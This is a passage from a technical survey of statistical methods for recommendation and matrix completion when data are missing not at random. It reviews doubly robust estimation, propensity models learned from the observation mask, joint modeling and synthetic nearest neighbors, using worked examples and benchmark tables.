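Many later papers keep the doubly robust formula and change how the models are trained. For example, *Enhanced Doubly Robust Learning for Debiasing Post-Click Conversion Rate Estimation* (2021) trains the imputation model to reduce the variance of the estimate, which means making the model most accurate where propensities are small.

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, giving probabilities too close to 0 or 1. In *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random*, Kweon and Yu (2024) address this by dividing users into groups and calibrating both models within each group.

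They also state a theorem that the bias is at most a constant times the calibration error of the propensities. But the propensity of 0.11 in the thousand ratings is perfectly calibrated and does not remove the bias, so the theorem needs a further condition, for example that cells with the same estimated propensity also have the same true propensity. That condition fails when the chance of observing a rating depends on its value.

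### Judging propensities by balance

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Propensity Matters*, propose a different test of propensities. If the propensities are right, weighting the observed cells by 1/P̂ᵢⱼ and the empty cells by 1/(1 − P̂ᵢⱼ) should make both sets resemble the whole table. The analyst can check this for any recorded feature φ, because features are available for empty cells too. The measure is the square of

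(1/N) × Σ [ Rᵢⱼ / P̂ᵢⱼ − (1 − Rᵢⱼ) / (1 − P̂ᵢⱼ) ] × φᵢⱼ, summed over all cells

Suppose a table has 400 cells for loud songs and 600 for quiet ones, and listeners have rated 80 of the loud cells and 20 of the quiet ones. A propensity of 0.1 for every cell is perfectly calibrated, since 100 of the 1,000 cells have ratings. But the weighted observed cells represent 800 loud cells, while the weighted empty cells represent about 356. With propensities of 80/400 for loud songs and 20/600 for quiet ones, both sets represent 400 loud cells and 600 quiet ones. Checking balance reveals the mistake that this calibration check misses. *Debiased Recommendation via Wasserstein Causal Balancing* also measures balance, on the grounds that propensities with a perfect statistical fit to the mask may still leave selection bias.

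However, a balance test covers only what the analyst has recorded. In a MovieLens simulation by Zheng and colleagues, which ratings were observed depended on their values. A doubly robust method trained for balance had a balance error of 0.64, while the other five methods had errors between 5.6 and 6.6. But it had the largest bias, 0.186, compared with 0.064 for the original method by Wang and colleagues. The method with the best calibration had a bias of 0.029.

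Zheng and colleagues conclude that improving one measure does not reliably improve the others, and they try to control several at once. During training, a second network is trained to find the cell weights that maximize the gap between the mask and the propensities, and the propensity model then learns to reduce that gap. The next table shows their results on random ratings. The score, AUC, is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen liked item above a randomly chosen disliked one, so guessing scores 0.5.

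| Method | Yahoo! | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.673 | 0.703 |
| Weighting | 0.678 | 0.717 |
| Doubly robust, as in 2019 | 0.685 | 0.723 |
| Trained for low variance | 0.684 | 0.727 |
| Stabilized | 0.688 | 0.735 |
| Trained for balance | 0.690 | 0.734 |
| Calibrated | 0.698 | 0.736 |
| Several measures at once | 0.717 | 0.749 |

The 2019 method gained 0.012 on Yahoo! over no correction, and the later changes added another 0.032. More accurate propensities may not explain the latest gain. The best method's calibration error on Yahoo! was about 0.95, where 0 is perfect. Only about 2% of the cells have ratings, so if the error was calculated over the whole table, as the paper's definition implies, the estimated propensities were close to 1 almost everywhere. The weights would then have been close to 1 too, and would have corrected very little.

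### Hidden confounding and the KuaiRec test

If the propensities cannot be exact, an analyst can instead assume a limit on how wrong they are. An earlier method called the Robust Deconfounder assumes that hidden traits change the odds of observing a cell by at most a factor Γ. If the features imply a propensity p, the correct weight then lies between

1 + (1/p − 1) / Γ and 1 + (1/p − 1) × Γ

Training minimizes the rating model's error under the worst weights in this range. For the thousand ratings, p is 0.11, and a Γ of 2 allows weights from about 5.05 to 17.2. The correct weights are 5 for a rating of 5 and 50 for a rating of 1. Γ would have to be about 6 for the range to include both, but the analyst cannot determine this from the mask and the recorded features.

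*PUID* replaces the single factor with a separate one for each user-item pair, calculated from how much the recorded features reveal about the mask. The paper argues that hidden traits matter less where the features predict the mask well. This implies that the factor should shrink as the features become more informative, but in the paper's formula it grows.

The paper's largest gains are on KuaiRec, a dataset of short videos. It includes a block of 1,411 users and 3,327 videos with about 99.6% of the cells filled, so researchers can test predictions on almost every user-video pair in the block instead of a small random sample. The ratings are based on how much of each video people watched. The table gives the average AUC per user and a ranking score for each user's top 50 videos.

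| Method | AUC per user | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factorization | 0.678 | 0.662 |
| Doubly robust | 0.747 | 0.674 |
| Doubly robust, one factor Γ | 0.764 | 0.641 |
| Doubly robust, separate factors | 0.768 | 0.652 |
| Separate factors and a benchmark model | 0.772 | 0.655 |

The ordinary doubly robust method accounts for most of the gain in AUC. Protection against hidden confounding raises AUC by up to another 0.025, but the resulting top 50 is worse than the one from ordinary factorization. For a video service, which shows people only the top of the list, that loss could outweigh the gain in AUC. On Yahoo! and Coat, using separate factors raised the AUC of the doubly robust method by less than 0.005.

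The KuaiRec result also depends on an artificial mask. The researchers made the training data by hiding cells of the nearly complete block, with probabilities based on estimated propensities for each kind of feedback. The test is reliable, but it does not measure how well the method handles the selection on the real service.

### Gains without random ratings, and with a few

Kang, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *BPL*, compared methods trained without random ratings. On Yahoo!, a stabilized doubly robust method had a mean squared error of 1.327 on the random test, 31% lower than the 1.937 from ordinary training. On Coat, it reduced the error from 1.284 to 1.088, or 15%. The Yahoo! error is still far above the 0.989 that Schnabel and colleagues reached in 2016 with a simpler method and about 2,700 random ratings.

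Kang and colleagues' method had an error of 0.987 on Yahoo! and 0.986 on Coat without weighting any ratings by propensity. When they weighted the ratings by estimated propensities instead, the error on Yahoo! was 1.694. For empty cells that resemble the observed ones, their model learns from the predictions of an ordinarily trained model. For the other empty cells, it learns from its own predictions, provided they have stayed consistent during training. Training also makes the model's internal representations of observed and empty cells more alike.

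The method still assumes that consistent predictions are usually correct, and its success on Yahoo! depended on the settings. Changing the strength of the training on empty cells changed the error on random ratings from 0.991 to 1.420, but the error on self-selected ratings only from 1.469 to 1.484. A service without random ratings would have to choose the strength using only the second, much smaller difference.

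Kang and colleagues also found that doubly robust methods did considerably worse than ordinary training at predicting self-selected ratings. The weighting improved predictions for the kinds of cells people rarely rate but worsened them for the kinds they often rate. A service that wants to predict what its users will do next may therefore prefer the uncorrected model.

A few ratings collected at random can address hidden confounding more directly. In *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2023) train a model on self-selected ratings and use a small random set to correct its parameters. They alternate this with learning new weights for the self-selected ratings, and apply the procedure to four existing methods.

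Random ratings also restore the doubly robust guarantee, because the analyst who draws the sample knows its propensities. Suppose a service picks 100 of the thousand cells at random and obtains all their ratings. Each cell had a 0.1 probability of being picked, whatever its rating. The imputation model may still predict an error of 1.3 everywhere, but the errors in the random cells average about 6.7, so correcting the predictions with those cells alone adds the missing 5.4. The estimate is unbiased even with this imputation model, though a better one would make it less variable. However, users have to spend time on items they would not have chosen, which Kang and colleagues give as a reason why services rarely collect such data.

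## Learning the observation probabilities from the pattern of gaps

A service that never collects random ratings still has one complete table, the observation mask. The mask of Yahoo! R3 has 15.4 million entries, of which about 2% are ones. Each entry is 1 with probability equal to its cell's propensity. A single entry provides little information about that propensity, but an analyst can pool entries if many cells have similar propensities.

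Suppose the thousand ratings from earlier belong to 20 listeners and 50 songs. Ten listeners love all the songs and ten hate them all. With propensities of 0.20 and 0.02, each fan rates about ten songs and each of the others rates about one, so the analyst can mostly tell the two groups apart from the mask alone. About 20% of the fans' cells are filled in, compared with 2% of the others'. Weighting each rating by the inverse of its group's share gives the correct mean of 3 without any ratings collected at random.

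### Propensities with low nuclear norm

Wei Ma and George Chen developed this idea into a general method in *Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion*. They noticed that the masks of Coat and MovieLens 100K fall into blocks once the rows and columns are sorted. They found, for example, that some MovieLens users tend to rate action, science fiction and war films but not documentaries.

Their model writes each propensity as

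Pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−Aᵢⱼ))

and assumes that the table A has a low nuclear norm. Any table is a sum of rank-one patterns, each made by multiplying a list of row scores by a list of column scores, and its singular values measure how strong these patterns are. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, while the nuclear norm is their sum. A table with a few strong patterns and many faint ones can therefore have a high rank but a fairly low nuclear norm.

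Ma and Chen choose the A that maximizes the log-likelihood of the mask,

Σ [Rᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ + (1 − Rᵢⱼ) log(1 − Pᵢⱼ)], summed over all cells

subject to limits on A's nuclear norm and on its largest entry. This problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best, as the LaunchCast model could. Davenport and colleagues had designed the algorithm in 2014 to complete tables of yes-or-no ratings. Since the mask has no gaps, here it only smooths out the randomness of the tosses. The resulting propensities then go into the weighted objective that Schnabel and colleagues used.

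For a table with m rows and n columns, let τ√(mn) be the limit on the nuclear norm. If the true A is within the limits and the cells are observed independently, then with high probability the mean squared error of the propensities is at most

4eτ × (1/√m + 1/√n)

where e is about 2.718. The estimates therefore approach the true propensities as the table grows, and so does the weighted estimate of a completion's error, though more slowly. For tables of ordinary size the bound has no force. Coat has 290 rows, 300 columns and an average propensity of 0.08, so τ must be at least 2.4 and the bound is at least 3.1, although a squared error between probabilities cannot exceed 1. With the same τ, guaranteeing a typical error of 0.1 would take about 28 million rows and as many columns. The case for using the method on real data therefore depends on experiments.

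The table shows mean squared errors on Coat's random ratings for six completion algorithms.

| Algorithm | No weights | Weights from the mask | Weights from logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic matrix factorization | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.025 |
| SVD (factorization with user and item adjustments) | 1.203 | 1.202 | 1.234 |
| SVD++ | 1.208 | 1.248 | 1.418 |
| softImpute | 1.064 | 0.998 | 1.069 |
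| Max-norm | 1.168 | 1.471 | 1.537 |
| Weighted trace norm | 1.396 | 1.396 | 1.340 |

Ma and Chen conclude that weights from the mask typically work at least as well as weights from logistic regression or naive Bayes, which need recorded features or random ratings. On Coat, however, logistic regression is a weak comparison, because it made five of the six algorithms worse than no weighting. Weights from the mask improved softImpute by 6%, made almost no difference to three algorithms and made two worse. In a simulation based on the horror and romance example, they cut SVD's error from 1.359 to 0.861 but raised softImpute's from 0.374 to 0.412.

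On MovieLens 100K, the weights reduced SVD's error from 0.862 to 0.821. But the test ratings were self-selected, so this gain is not evidence that the weights removed the selection bias.

### Propensity as an unknown function of the value

Bhattacharya and Chatterjee (2021), in *Matrix Completion with Data-Dependent Missingness Probabilities*, assume self-masking instead. They rescale the ratings to run from −1 to 1. A cell with underlying value m (its rating without noise) has propensity f(m), for an unknown function f.

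Their main method begins by filling every gap with a zero. A cell then has probability f(m) of containing a rating, whose mean is m, and otherwise contains a zero, so its expected value is m × f(m). The expected value of its mask entry is f(m), so dividing the cell's expected value by the mask's gives m. Among the ten listeners who hate the songs, the zero-filled table averages −0.02 and the mask averages 0.02. The ratio is −1, which corresponds to a rating of 1 on the original scale.

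The contents of a single cell are too random for this division, so the method smooths both tables first.

1. Fill the gaps with zeros and compute the singular values of the resulting table.
2. Keep only the patterns whose singular values are at least about 2.02 × √n, where n is the longer side of the table. Noise alone rarely produces a singular value above 2√n.
3. Smooth the mask in the same way.
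4. Divide the first smoothed table by the second, cell by cell, and cut off any result outside the range from −1 to 1.

Smoothing works only if the underlying tables have approximately low rank. Ma and Chen assume something similar about the propensities, but Bhattacharya and Chatterjee prove that the propensities have approximately low rank whenever the ratings have low rank. A low-rank table can be reordered so that it is close to a table of uniform blocks. Applying f to every cell keeps the blocks uniform, so the propensity table is also close to low rank.

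The proof requires f to be Lipschitz, meaning its rate of change is bounded, so cells with similar values have similar propensities. This holds automatically if the underlying values come from a fixed, finite set. The proof also requires f to be above zero at the values that occur in the table. The function does not have to rise with the rating, so it can describe people who rate what they love and what they hate.

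Under these conditions, the error falls to zero as the table grows while its rank stays bounded, so two clearly different low-rank tables cannot both explain the data from a very large table. The online shop could not use this result because each customer had only one rating to give. Without rows and columns of ratings, the shop could not tell which customers who gave no rating resembled which respondents.

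To recover f, the analyst sorts the cells into bins by their estimated values and computes the fraction of cells in each bin that are observed. Narrow bins follow the shape of f more closely but are more sensitive to errors in the estimated values.

In simulations with 500-by-500 tables, the method had a mean squared error of 0.007 at rank 4 and 0.033 at rank 10. The same kind of smoothing without a correction for unequal propensities had errors of 0.060 and 0.062.

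For ratings without noise, Bhattacharya and Chatterjee offer another method, which finds the table with the lowest nuclear norm that matches every observed entry exactly, without estimating propensities. It recovered a rank-7 table almost perfectly when the propensities ranged from 0.3 to 0.8, because every observed entry was accurate. In one simulation with noisy entries, its error was 0.112, compared with 0.017 for the method that divides the two tables. It was also slow, taking two and a half hours on a table that the other method completed in under a second.

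The dividing method works poorly on sparse data. In a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and a propensity of 0.05 everywhere, the mask's only real pattern has a singular value of about 50. This is below the threshold of about 64, so the method discards the pattern as noise.

Bhattacharya and Chatterjee also estimated f for two real datasets. For Film Trust, where about 1.1% of the possible film ratings are available, the estimated propensity rises with the rating but dips near the top. For the Jester jokes, it is highest for jokes of middling quality, the reverse of what LaunchCast listeners reported about songs. They call this shape "mysterious", and they had no random ratings to check it against. Both curves are questionable because a single f gives a hit and an obscure song the same propensity if a listener would rate them equally. Large differences in popularity probably distorted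 the LaunchCast model's estimates in this way.

### The mask as evidence about taste

So far we have used the mask only to correct for selection, but it also contains information about the missing ratings, since a user who rates only war films probably likes war films.

Jedra, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Observation Bias to Improve Matrix Completion*, assume that the same hidden traits determine both the mask and the outcomes. Their method groups similar users by comparing their rows in a smoothed mask, and similar items by comparing their columns. It then averages the outcomes within each block of similar users and items, and uses the other blocks to fill those with too little data. Jedra and colleagues tested it on data from Glance, a service that shows content on phone lock screens, where the outcome was the logarithm of the time a user spent on an item. Its mean squared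 error was 28 times smaller than a standard method's. However, 53% of that table was filled, far more than in a typical table of ratings.

The traits behind the mask and the ratings may overlap without being identical. In *Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness*, Chen and colleagues give the example of a film's cinematography, which may affect how people rate it but not whether they do. Whether a streaming service carries the film affects only whether they rate it. Their model from 2026 has one equation for the ratings and one for the mask:

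Xᵢⱼ = uᵢ · vⱼ + aᵢ + εᵢⱼ

P(Rᵢⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ · tⱼ + bᵢ)))

Here uᵢ and vⱼ are the hidden traits that influence the ratings, and sᵢ and tⱼ are those that influence the mask. The term aᵢ accounts for how generously user i rates, and bᵢ accounts for how active the user is.

To connect the equations, the model gives each user a master list gᵢ and computes both uᵢ and sᵢ from it as weighted sums, with the same weights for every user. It does the same for items. The length of the master list determines how much the equations share. If uᵢ has eight numbers and sᵢ has ten, a master list of 18 numbers means they share nothing. With a master list of ten, every trait that affects the ratings also affects the mask.

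The fitting procedure minimizes

w × ½ Σ (Xᵢⱼ − uᵢ · vⱼ − aᵢ)², summed over the seen cells

− (1 − w) × Σ [Rᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ + (1 − Rᵢⱼ) log(1 − Pᵢⱼ)], summed over all cells

plus a penalty that picks one of many equivalent ways to write the same model. The first sum measures the fit to the ratings. The second is the log-likelihood that Ma and Chen maximize, and w, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. Because the loss is not convex, the algorithm first fits the two equations separately, combines the resulting traits into master lists, and then improves everything together in small steps. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large enough tables, the separate fits are a good enough start if they begin reasonably close to the truth themselves.

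In their simulations, the analyst saw about 15% or 35% of the entries. When the equations shared no traits, the joint fit was no better than separate fits, and its advantage grew as they shared more. Weighting with propensities estimated from the mask was only slightly better than softImpute when data were plentiful, and no better otherwise. The comparison favored the joint method because the data came from its own model and the researchers gave it the correct list lengths.

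They also tested the model on 97,953 MovieLens ratings, which fill about 9% of a table of 943 users and 1,152 films. They hid the test cells in the mask as well, because otherwise the mask would have revealed that users had rated them. The joint model's root-mean-square error was more than 0.02 lower than that of every competing method on all five test sets. Weighting did worse than softImpute.

The best-fitting master lists had 12 numbers for users and 10 for films. All eight film traits that affect the ratings were therefore among the 10 that affect the mask. The users' master lists also predicted age and gender better than the traits from the ratings alone did, which supports the idea that the mask contains information about people.

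### Weighting or joint modeling

Chen and colleagues argue that weighting is a poor choice when few entries are observed, because most propensities are then close to zero, which makes the weights unstable. Some advocates of weighting accept this. Mao, Wong and Chen (2018), in *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism*, estimated propensities from the Yahoo! mask with a method similar to Ma and Chen's. The largest was about 24,000 times the smallest, so weighting would count a rating from the cells least likely to be observed about 24,000 times as much as one from the cells most likely to be observed.

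Clipping the extreme propensities afterwards would not correct the others, which the extreme ones may already have distorted. Mao and colleagues therefore estimate the table of propensities again, with a tighter limit on how far it can depart from its average level. They show that this can give a better error bound than clipping. Chen and colleagues reply that imposing the limit means deliberately using a wrong model of the mask, and that it is hard to choose a limit that balances this error against the instability.

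The main argument for weighting is that it does not need a correct model of the ratings. Ma and Chen's theorem assumes only that the ratings are bounded. In the joint model, a mistake in either equation can distort the traits that both use. The mask could also dominate the fit, since the MovieLens table has about eleven times as many mask entries as ratings. Cross-validation gave w = 0.7, which puts extra weight on the ratings.

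The theorem covers the weighted error estimate only for a table chosen without looking at the observed ratings. A table that copies every observed rating has a weighted error of zero even if its other entries are nonsense, so the analyst still has to assume low rank or some other structure to fill the gaps.

The MovieLens result does not settle the disagreement either. Chen and colleagues aimed to predict ratings of films that users had not seen, but they tested on held-out ratings that users had chosen to give. That kind of test ranked the LaunchCast models in exactly the wrong order, and it tends to disadvantage weighting. The joint model may well be better across the whole table too, but showing this would require a random test sample, such as the one in Yahoo! R3.

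### Selection that leaves no pattern

All three approaches can fail on the other version of the thousand ratings, in which every cell has an underlying value of 3 and the listener's mood turns it into a 1 or a 5. The propensities of a 1 and a 5 are the same as before, but because moods vary at random from cell to cell, the mask looks as if each cell were observed independently with probability 0.11.

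Ma and Chen's method would give every rating the same weight, and the mean would stay at 4.64. In Bhattacharya and Chatterjee's method, the zero-filled table averages 0.09 and the mask averages 0.11. Their ratio is about 0.82, which again corresponds to a rating of 4.64. The joint model would fit the observed ratings with values around 4.64 and learn nothing from the mask, which has no pattern.

Each approach excludes this case by assumption. Random moods would give the table of propensities a high nuclear norm, which Ma and Chen rule out. Bhattacharya and Chatterjee let the propensity depend on the underlying value but not on the noise, so their self-masking is a special case of selection on latent factors. Chen and colleagues assume in their proofs that the noise is independent of the mask. We cannot confirm these assumptions from the mask and the observed ratings, because a table of underlying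 values near 4.64 with no selection could produce the same data.

The guarantees also require every propensity to be positive. Ma and Chen acknowledge that their theory does not hold when a propensity is exactly zero, and the bound for the joint model has the square of the smallest propensity in its denominator. Halving the smallest propensity while the largest stays the same makes the bound four times as large. Joint modeling therefore avoids unstable weights, but rarely observed entries remain difficult to handle.

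Suppose the ten listeners who hate the songs never rate any of them. There are then no low ratings to weight more heavily. Bhattacharya and Chatterjee's estimate becomes zero divided by zero, which their method replaces with 3, the middle of the scale. The joint model could estimate these listeners' tastes from their empty rows, but only by extending a relationship fitted to other people. Agarwal and colleagues instead look for conditions under which the other observed entries determine such cells.

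## Recovering entries that could never have been observed

Suppose a noiseless rank-one table has two rows and two columns. The first row is 2 and 4, and the second is 3 and a missing entry. In a rank-one table every row is a multiple of the same vector, so the second row must be 1.5 times the first and the missing entry must be 6. The other three entries determine this value regardless of how they came to be observed, even if large values never appear and the 6 therefore had a propensity of zero.

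The same holds for higher ranks, but more entries must be observed. If a table has exactly low rank and no noise, selection cannot distort the observed entries. It does harm only if it leaves too few of them or leaves them in the wrong places. If the 3 were missing as well, the second row would be empty and could be any multiple of the first. The ten listeners who never rate any songs also have empty rows, so low rank alone cannot recover their ratings. It might be enough if each of them had rated a few songs that everyone rates.

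### A weighted combination of other rows

Agarwal and colleagues turned this idea into a method for noisy tables in 2021, called synthetic nearest neighbors, and expanded it in 2026. To estimate one missing cell, the method looks for two sets:

- Anchor rows are other rows that have an entry in the missing cell's column.
- Anchor columns are other columns that have an entry in the missing cell's row.

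Every anchor row must also have an observed entry in every anchor column. The target row and column and their anchors then form a small table with only the target entry missing.

Suppose Cleo never watches horror films, and we want to know how she would rate one that Ana and Ben have seen. All three have rated the same comedy and the same drama.

| | Comedy | Drama | Horror film |
|---|---|---|---|
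| Ana | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cleo | 4 | 2 | ? |

Cleo's first two ratings equal −1 times Ana's plus 1.5 times Ben's. Applying the same weights to the horror film gives −5 + 6 = 1. This is lower than any rating the film has received, so inverse propensity weighting could not have produced it from that film's ratings. An ordinary nearest-neighbor method would predict 4, the rating from Ben, who is most like Cleo.

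For noisy tables, the method has four steps.

1. Search the mask for a fully observed block of anchor rows and columns.
2. Compute the block's singular values and keep only its t strongest patterns, which removes much of the noise. Call the result S.
3. Find the weights β that best reproduce the target row i from the anchor rows, by minimizing Σ (Yᵢq − Σ βₗ Sₗq)², where Y is the table of observed entries, the outer sum runs over anchor columns q and the inner one over anchor rows l. If several sets of weights fit equally well, take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
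4. Predict the missing cell in column j as Σ βₗ Yₗⱼ, and cut off any result outside the rating scale.

Steps 2 and 3 together are called principal component regression. The idea of combining rows comes from synthetic controls, which economists have used to estimate what cigarette sales in California would have been without the state's 1988 tobacco law. They build a "synthetic California" from other states, usually with nonnegative weights that add up to one. Synthetic nearest neighbors drops both restrictions, so its prediction for Cleo can fall outside the range of Ana's and Ben's ratings.

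Working with columns instead of rows gives the same estimate. For Ana and Ben, the horror rating equals 1.5 times the drama rating minus half the comedy rating, and the same formula gives 1 for Cleo.

### What the anchors must have in common with the target

In the low-rank model, the underlying value of a cell is uᵢ · vⱼ, the product of the row's hidden traits and the column's. The method's main condition is that the target row's traits are a weighted combination of the anchor rows' traits:

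uᵢ = Σ βₗ uₗ

Multiplying both sides by vⱼ gives uᵢ · vⱼ = Σ βₗ (uₗ · vⱼ), so the right weights recover the missing value exactly. Such weights exist when uᵢ lies in the span of the anchor rows' traits. No anchor row has to resemble the target. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a table whose first three rows begin 1, 2, 3; 2, 4, 6; and 3, 6, 9. These rows can be far apart even though each is a multiple of the others.

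The method learns the weights from the anchor columns, so to use them on the target column it needs a second condition, that the target column's traits lie in the span of the anchor columns' traits. Neither condition involves propensities, so the missing cell may have had no chance of being observed, and observing one entry may rule out observing another, as long as the anchors exist and have the right traits.

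Selection can still break these conditions. Suppose tolerance for gore affects only how people rate gory films. If neither the comedy nor the drama is gory, we can't infer Cleo's tolerance from her ratings of them, and the prediction for a gory horror film could be badly wrong. Agarwal and colleagues suggest checking how well the anchor rows reproduce the target row. A poor fit is a reason to doubt the prediction, but a good fit is only weak evidence that it is accurate, because the combination in this example fits Cleo's two known ratings perfectly.

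Finding enough anchors is also difficult in sparse tables. Using d anchor rows and d anchor columns to fill a gap requires d² + 2d particular entries to be observed. If the 2% of entries observed in Yahoo! R3 were scattered at random, the expected number of sets with three anchor rows and three anchor columns for a given gap would be about three in a million. Even in a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, about 40% of the entries would have to be observed before we could expect one set with ten anchor rows and ten anchor columns.

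An uneven mask can therefore help. Streaming services often ask new users to rate a standard list of films, and those films can serve as anchor columns. In policy data, the years before any region adopted a program can also be anchor columns.

### The error bound for a single entry

Most theory of matrix completion bounds the average error over the table. Agarwal and colleagues bound the error of each estimated entry. Let a be the number of anchor rows, b the number of anchor columns, r the rank of the anchor block without noise, σ the size of the noise and L the logarithm of a × b. If the underlying values lie between −1 and 1, then with high probability the error is at most a constant times

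σr / √min(a, b) + √(σr) × L^¼ / min(b, a² / (σ²L))^¼

This bound does not include the smallest propensity, which appears in the denominator of the usual bounds. With equal numbers of anchor rows and columns and a fixed rank, the second term shrinks more slowly, roughly like one over the fourth root of the number of anchor rows. Halving it takes about 16 times as many of each.

Besides the two span conditions, the theorem assumes that the noise is independent between cells and rarely extreme, that the analyst keeps the right number of patterns, and that no pattern in the anchor block is too weak. The rank-one table shows why weak patterns are a problem. If its first row were 0.2 and 0.4, the gap would still be 6, but an error that raised the 0.2 to 0.3 would lower the estimate to 4. With 2 and 4 in the first row, the same error of 0.1 lowers it only to about 5.7.

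The 2026 version also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. If the noise has the same variance σ² in every cell, the variance of the prediction is approximately

σ² × (Σ βₗ² + Σ α_q² + Σ βₗ² × Σ α_q²)

where α_q are the weights on the anchor columns. For Cleo, this gives a standard deviation of about 3.7σ. If ordinary ratings are off by half a point, the prediction of 1 is off by almost two points. Two anchor rows are far too few in practice, and with many anchors the weights can be small enough for most of the noise to cancel. In simulations with tables from 25 by 25 up to 500 by 500, the method's 90% confidence intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time.

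Dropping positivity increases the number of observations needed. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that estimating every entry of an n-by-n table with an error of about δ takes on the order of nr²/δ⁴ observations, ignoring logarithmic factors, when all entries can share one set of anchors. A method designed for randomly missing entries needs about nr/δ² to reach the same error on average. With a rank r of 5 and δ = 0.1, the ratio of these two expressions is 500.

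### Three masks over the same kind of table

Agarwal and colleagues simulated a noiseless rank-5 matrix of ratings for 100 users and 100 films to see how the mask affects recovery. They tested three masks, each of which revealed about 35% of the entries.

- Under the random mask, every rating had a propensity of 0.35.
- Under the value-dependent mask, users were more likely to rate films that they strongly liked or disliked. A quarter of the users and a quarter of the films had many ratings, while only 2% of the cells outside these groups had one. Every propensity was at least 0.01, and the entries appeared independently.
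- Under the genre mask, each user rated each of 21 core films with probability 0.93. They rated every other film in their favorite genre and none outside it, so many propensities were exactly zero and the entries depended on one another.

The researchers compared their method with two others that correct for unequal propensities: softImpute with weights learned from the mask, as Ma and Chen proposed, and singular value thresholding with Bhattacharya and Chatterjee's correction. They measured the root-mean-square error on the missing entries over ten runs.

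With the random mask, synthetic nearest neighbors and softImpute had much lower errors than singular value thresholding. With the value-dependent mask, synthetic nearest neighbors remained accurate, while the other two had much larger errors. Synthetic nearest neighbors also had the lowest average error with the genre mask, although its results varied more from run to run.

These tables suit the method well because they contain no noise and the core films supplied the anchors. Without noise, selection could do harm only through coverage, as in the two-by-two example. How well the method compares also depends on which competitors are chosen. Agarwal and colleagues had tried more methods in their 2021 simulation of 80 users and 80 films. They also tested the methods on real cigarette sales in 38 American states from 1970 to 2000. The table gives root-mean-square errors, in rating points for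 the films and in packs per person for the cigarettes.

| Method | Films, all propensities positive | Films, some propensities zero | Cigarette sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| softImpute, weights from the mask | 1.21 | 1.52 | 100 |
| Max-norm, weights from the mask | 0.05 | 0.23 | 100 |
| SVD, no weights | 0.14 | 0.49 | 14.9 |
| Ordinary nearest neighbors | 0.51 | 0.40 | 15.4 |
| Synthetic nearest neighbors | 0.08 | 0.20 | 10.3 |

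SoftImpute was by far the weakest of these methods on the films. The max-norm method, another low-rank algorithm, was slightly better than synthetic nearest neighbors when all propensities were positive. When some were zero, it was slightly worse, by less than the typical variation between runs. The 2026 comparison did not include the max-norm method. The film results show that recovery without positivity is possible, but synthetic nearest neighbors was only slightly better than the best alternative in that case.

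The cigarette data are a harder test because they contain real noise. The researchers pretended that some states had adopted a tobacco program in 1989 and hid their sales from then on. States whose sales had fallen most had a 50% chance of having these sales hidden, and those whose sales had fallen least had a 10% chance. The error of synthetic nearest neighbors was about 30% lower than that of the next best method, while max-norm failed completely.

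Methods of this family show a smaller advantage on other real data. *N²-Bench* (Chin, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2025) tested several relatives of synthetic nearest neighbors, but not the method itself. SoftImpute predicted MovieLens ratings about as well as these relatives did, and predicted fitness-app users' step counts about as well as the standard versions did. The MovieLens test used ratings of films people had chosen to rate, so it doesn't show which method is better for the films they avoid. The same problem arises when an analyst uses held-out entries to choose the settings for synthetic nearest neighbors. Agarwal and colleagues recommend testing on observed cells whose rows, columns and surrounding gaps resemble those of the missing cell, but they call this a heuristic.

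### If an entry appears because its noise was high

The method assumes selection on latent factors, so the mask must not depend on the noise. No test can confirm this, because the analyst sees only the sum of a cell's underlying value and its noise.

Suppose each entry in the earlier table, with 2 and 4 in the first row and 3 and 6 in the second, now has noise of +1 or −1, with equal probability. People report a value only when the noise is +1. The analyst sees 3, 5 and 4 instead of 2, 4 and 3, and the rank-one rule gives 4 × 5 / 3, or about 6.7.

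More data make this worse. In a large table of the same kind, every observed entry would be exactly 1 above its underlying value. Adding 1 to every cell of a rank-one table usually produces a rank-two table, so an analyst looking at the singular values would keep two patterns and estimate the gap as 7. The anchor rows would reproduce the target row perfectly, and the confidence interval would be very narrow.

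Weaker selection causes a smaller error. With the propensities from the listener-mood example (0.20 when the noise is +1 and 0.02 when it is −1), the estimate approaches 6.82 as the number of anchors grows.

The error can also be larger than the noise. Suppose people always report values in the first column, without noise, but report values in the second column only when the noise is +1. The analyst sees 2 and 5 in the first row and 3 in the second. The weight of 1.5 is correct, but the method multiplies it by the observed 5 instead of the true 4, so the estimate is 7.5 instead of 6.

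Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on why entries are observed. A government is responding to a lasting trait if it adopts a tobacco program because its population has smoked heavily for decades, but partly to noise if it does so because sales jumped in a single year. In the cigarette experiment, the chance of adoption depended on actual sales, including their noise, but the rule averaged sales over many years, so much of the noise probably canceled out.

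### Policy data with whole blocks missing

In economics, a panel is a table that tracks regions or companies over time. If some of the regions or companies adopt a policy, the outcomes they would later have had without it form a block of missing entries.

Choi and Yuan (2023), in *Matrix Completion When Missing Is Not at Random*, start from the observation that a standard low-rank fit works well if the table has very few gaps, even when selection determines where they are. They therefore split the missing block into small groups. They attach each group to the observed entries around it, fit that smaller table with a penalty on its nuclear norm, and then assemble the results. If N₀ units never adopt the policy and T₀ periods come before it, the largest error in any entry shrinks like

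1/√N₀ + 1/√T₀

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the noise and the table's structure. An earlier analysis of fitting the whole table at once gave a bound that need not shrink when the number of periods grows as fast as the number of units. In simulations, splitting the block was also much more accurate, provided N₀ and T₀ were not too small.

The two methods make similar assumptions. Choi and Yuan require every pattern in the table to appear about as strongly in the units without the policy, and in the periods before it, as in the other units and periods. This is a stricter form of the span conditions. They also assume that the noise has the same distribution whatever the mask looks like, which rules out selection on noise.

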